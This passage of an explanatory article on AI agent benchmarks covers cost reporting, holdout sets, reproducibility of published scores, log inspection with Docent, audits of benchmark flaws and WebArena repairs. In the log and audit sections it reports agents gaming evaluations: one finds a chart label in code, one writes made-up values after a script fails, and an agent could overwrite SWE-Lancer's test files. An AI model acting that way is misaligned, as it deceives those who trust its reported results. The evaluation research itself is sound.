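In principle, a buyer can multiply the probability of each kind of mistake by the cost of the harm it does, and add the results to the running cost. If a wrong booking costs $200 to put right, one more of them per thousand tasks would add 20 cents per task, which is more than the 16 cents that ParetoSaddler saved on ClawMark. But the harm differs from one business to another, so no public leaderboard can supply these figures. It can, however, report types of failure separately. The HAL team took a step towards this by using a language model to search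 the logs for dangerous actions, but its frontiers still plot only accuracy against running cost.

### Cost reporting by late 2026

Cost figures are now common on leaderboards. The independent tester Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task alongside its model scores. Game Arena, where models compete at games, similarly reports costs and ratings for 39 models, according to *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the third-highest rating there but was not on the cost-rating frontier, because Gemini 4 Argon was rated slightly higher and cost about half as much per turn.

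*The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks complete agents, each a scaffold paired with a model, by their average results on six benchmarks. At launch, the top agent solved 73% of tasks at $8.54 per task, and the fourth-place agent solved 62% at $0.66. Moving from fourth to first costs about $72 for each additional task solved. Splitting tasks randomly between these two agents would achieve higher accuracy than using either the second- or third-place agent for the same money. Failed runs cost 20–54% more than successful ones, so unreliable agents also tend to cost more to run.

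It is hard to say how much of this change is due to the Princeton paper. Neither the leaderboard's launch post nor ParetoSaddler's references mention it, and companies paying several dollars per task had reason to ask about cost anyway.

Costs are harder to compare outside a fixed benchmark. Arena, which ranks agents from real users' sessions, found that later tasks in a session cost more because the model has to process everything before them. People also stay longer with models they like, so a plain average would make popular models look expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks in each session. It also lets readers draw separate frontiers for cheap, typical and expensive tasks, which helps buyers whose work is unlike the average.

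## Whether scores carry over and can be reproduced

A plot of cost against accuracy is useful to a buyer only if the agent would do about as well on tasks outside the benchmark and another team running the same agent would get about the same score. Kapoor and colleagues found problems with both conditions.

### Holdout sets

Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks. On many of these benchmarks, a developer could score 100% with a lookup table, a program that recognises each task and returns a stored answer. Anyone who read the code would notice a lookup table, but subtler kinds of overfitting are hard to spot. Kapoor and colleagues considered overfitting in agents a worse problem than language models seeing test questions during training, because an agent's developer can write knowledge of the tasks directly into the scaffold.

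The standard protection against overfitting in machine learning is a holdout set. A spam filter has only one job, so its holdout set can simply be more emails of the same kind. A general agent has to follow instructions that its developers never anticipated. The Princeton group therefore proposed that the more general an agent's purpose, the more the holdout set should differ from the tasks its developers can see. They sorted 33 benchmarks into four levels of generality.

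| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | US grade-school maths problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Booking a flight, even if the website changes | Cases unlike the public ones | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Any task on the web | Whole kinds of task | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

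Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even though the group gave credit for a stated intention to build one. Seventeen had no holdout at all. In the 2024 preprint, Kapoor and colleagues had counted 5 of 17, so the share fell slightly, from 29% to 24%, as the survey grew. The group's own CORE-Bench failed because its holdout consists of new papers from the same scientific disciplines, and under the survey's criteria it needed papers from other disciplines.

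The counts depend on judgement, because many benchmark developers hadn't specified a level of generality and the group had to guess. ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, has a holdout with unfamiliar rooms, which would have been enough for a task-specific benchmark. The survey treated it as domain-general, so it failed. The paper's tallies are also inconsistent, with ten task-specific and 18 domain-general benchmarks in the summary table but nine and 19 in the detailed list. These problems don't change the overall result much, since a benchmark with no holdout fails at every level.

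### STeP on WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. When the Princeton group examined its leaderboard, the web agent STeP was first with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the next entry.

STeP's developers wrote policies specifically for the tasks in WebArena. For example, several Reddit tasks require the agent to open a user's profile. STeP does this by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address, which stops working if the site changes its address format. An agent may need to call such policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks of failure add up.

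Kapoor and colleagues accepted that this design suited STeP's developers, who aimed to combine policies for fixed tasks known in advance. They objected to the leaderboard, because a buyer could take the 35.8% as a forecast of STeP's accuracy on ordinary websites. They predicted that its accuracy would be drastically lower on unfamiliar sites, but did not test this.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted benchmark developers to prevent such shortcuts, but doing so would be expensive. WebArena's developers would have to collect changes that real websites had made, build them into the benchmark's copies of websites, and keep them secret so that agent developers couldn't fit their agents to those changes too. Somebody would also have to run every submitted agent on the secret tasks. Even HAL, the Princeton group's later leaderboard, doesn't fully meet this standard. For two of its benchmarks, GAIA and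 AssistantBench, the group used the public test questions rather than the private sets behind the official leaderboards.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks, and public benchmarks have turned out to contain many. Generating variations of tasks automatically takes less work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommended benchmarks that let testers rename data fields, reorder responses or make tools fail at random. This makes memorised answers less useful, but it doesn't show whether an agent can handle a new kind of task, so it can't replace the holdouts that domain-general benchmarks need. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, lists the choice of holdout among the design decisions that change how agents rank.

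### Testing with human help

Kapoor and colleagues also worried that benchmarks can make agents look less useful than they are. Benchmarks usually test agents working alone, whereas real users correct them, add information and approve important steps such as sending an email. They cited a study by Quan Shi and colleagues in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

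This shows that people and models can do much better together, but not how much of the improvement comes from the model, because a skilled helper may supply a large part of the solution. Tests with people are also expensive, and the results vary with the helper's ability, so the group left them for future research.

Supervision also affects how accurate an agent needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

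### Why results were hard to reproduce

By "reproducible", Kapoor and colleagues meant that a paper's code and data are enough for someone else to obtain its results. They identified five causes of trouble:

1. Grading scripts assume a particular agent design, so developers of other kinds of agent write their own.
2. Researchers reuse benchmarks made for language models. HumanEval, for example, has no example tests for 3 of its 164 problems, and agents that check their code against such tests can't work on those three in the usual way.
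3. Testing is expensive, so developers rarely run an agent often enough to estimate the uncertainty in its score. At SWE-Agent's limit of $4 per task, one run through the 2,000-odd tasks of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000.
4. Agents act on websites and other software that can interfere with the test.
5. Without a standard procedure, bugs slip into both the agents and their evaluations.

The group then compared the published HumanEval scores with those from their own five runs of each agent.

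| Agent or model | Reported | Reproduced mean (lowest to highest run) |
|---|---|---|
| LATS, GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) |
| LDB, starting from Reflexion's code | 95.1% | 88.9% (86.6–91.5) |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 89.6% | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) |
| GPT-4 alone, LDB's baseline | 75.0% | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) |

The last two rows matter most for judging whether the agent's design helped. Debugging added 14.6 points to GPT-4's accuracy in LDB's published figures, but only 1.4 in the Princeton group's runs. A newer version of GPT-4 doesn't explain most of the difference, because the gain with the June 2023 version was still only 2.2 points, from 86.5% to 88.7%. The published gain was large mainly because the baseline was too low.

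The group traced much of the gap for LATS to how its developers tested it. They left out four problems, including the three without example tests, which raised the score by about two points if LATS would have failed all four. They also graded some solutions on only part of the hidden tests, which added about three points. Reflexion's developers left out the same three problems without reporting it. But Reflexion's published score was only a tenth of a point above the best of the five new runs, so that gap may be partly luck.

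The LDB paper reported 95.1% and said GPT-3.5 had written the initial code, but GPT-4 had written it. A reader could therefore have concluded that debugging lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. LDB's developers planned to correct this. LATS's developers planned to report the fourth missing problem, which they had removed because some of its tests caused an execution error.

WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that does the posting tasks one after another can fail because of their order. This affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation, but only two for one of WebArena's own agents. The limit didn't always lower the score. In one of STeP's original logs, the agent filled in a post, was told to wait and gave up, but the evaluation counted the task as a success. Thirty tasks are less than 4% of the benchmark, so the limit can't account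 for STeP's ten-point lead. STeP's developers had also removed eight tasks for unclear reasons.

### Inspecting agents' logs

Most of these errors do not show up in a final score. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to search 2,184 logs from four benchmarks. Docent uses a language model to look for behaviour that a researcher has described.

The most serious discovery was in TAU-bench, which simulates customer service. Its official code included an agent that learns from worked examples in its prompt, and some of those examples came from the test itself. A holdout can't protect a benchmark if its own developers distribute an agent that contains test cases. The HAL team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results.

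On AssistantBench, the search found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. In two of the three examples that the HAL team described, the agent carried on without using the answer. Docent may also have missed some cases. The team checked by hand whether samples of flagged logs showed the behaviour in question, but didn't check how many other logs Docent should have flagged.

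Shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to run a paper's code, were less ambiguous. One agent searched the code for a chart's axis label instead of producing the chart. Another wrote made-up values into the file after a script kept failing.

The logs also contained failures that the agents may not have caused. On three benchmarks, agents ran into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, so the share of failed tasks they would otherwise have solved may be lower.

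### Audits of the benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), including Kapoor and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, extended this kind of checking to ten widely used benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They checked whether an agent needs the ability under test to complete a task, and whether the grading correctly recognises success. Seven benchmarks failed the first check and seven failed the second.

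Some of the flaws were severe. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of TAU-bench's airline tasks, because some requests are impossible and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work.

Other flaws made agents look worse than they were. OSWorld, which tests general computer use, relied on live websites for some tasks, and changes to those sites had broken the grading of 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks, lowering one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues had warned of a different problem, that website changes could cause an agent with fixed policies to fail.

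WebArena's errors were smaller. Zhu and colleagues estimated that loose text matching and an unreliable language-model judge raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In a newsletter post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, Kang gave the example of an agent that was asked how long a route would take. It answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the benchmark accepted this even though the correct answer was 63 minutes.

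### Repairs to WebArena

Several teams have since corrected WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), written by agent developers, fixed 71 tasks with wrong labels, including one whose answer key had 24 orders instead of 21. It also warned that changes left on the websites by earlier runs can affect later ones. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) repaired task settings and graders that had counted failures as successes.

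The software company ServiceNow separately released a more systematic repair, WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as keeping the original setting while adding audited tasks and answers, consistent grading rules and version control. Scores now need to be reported with the benchmark version, since two results labeled "WebArena" may be based on different answer keys.

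Some of the old difficulties remain in the new release. *Web$hell* (2026) could use only 789 of the release's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data wouldn't download. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that can work through a website's programming interface. The agent can create the forum post a task asks for and still get no credit, because the grader checks for a particular request from a browser. This is the first of the five causes from 2024, a grader that assumes one agent design. Policies like STeP's could also still do well on WebArena-Verified because it keeps the original setting.

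Human review can catch some grading errors, but its results depend on which runs people check. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers checked every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark and restored successes that the grader had rejected, for example over formatting. This correction can only raise scores, because it leaves in place any wrong answers that the grader accepted, such as Kang's "45 + 8 minutes".

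### Repeated runs and reliability

Cost still discourages repeated testing. Most of HAL's results come from single runs because Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford more. Running everything five times would have cost about $200,000. A test repeated later may also run on a different model. The hosting company Together AI, for example, replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version without changing the name developers use to call it.

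Rabanser and colleagues focused their study on repetition. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times per task on GAIA and on TAU-bench's airline tasks. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Their measure of consistency uses *p*, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. The task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Over five runs, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Outside readers found a mistake in this calculation in the team's first preprint, and the published version corrects it.

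Consistency was low for all the models, so an agent that can solve a task often fails it on another attempt. Overall reliability includes consistency, robustness to changes, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Over the 24 months of releases, it improved moderately on TAU-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Many models were sensitive to rewording of the same instruction, though newer ones were generally somewhat better. The match between stated confidence and accuracy improved more clearly.

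Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The result may also be partly due to scoring, since an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it. Consistency is therefore useful to a buyer only alongside accuracy. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, so it doesn't show whether a different scaffold or a simple retry loop would make the same models more dependable.
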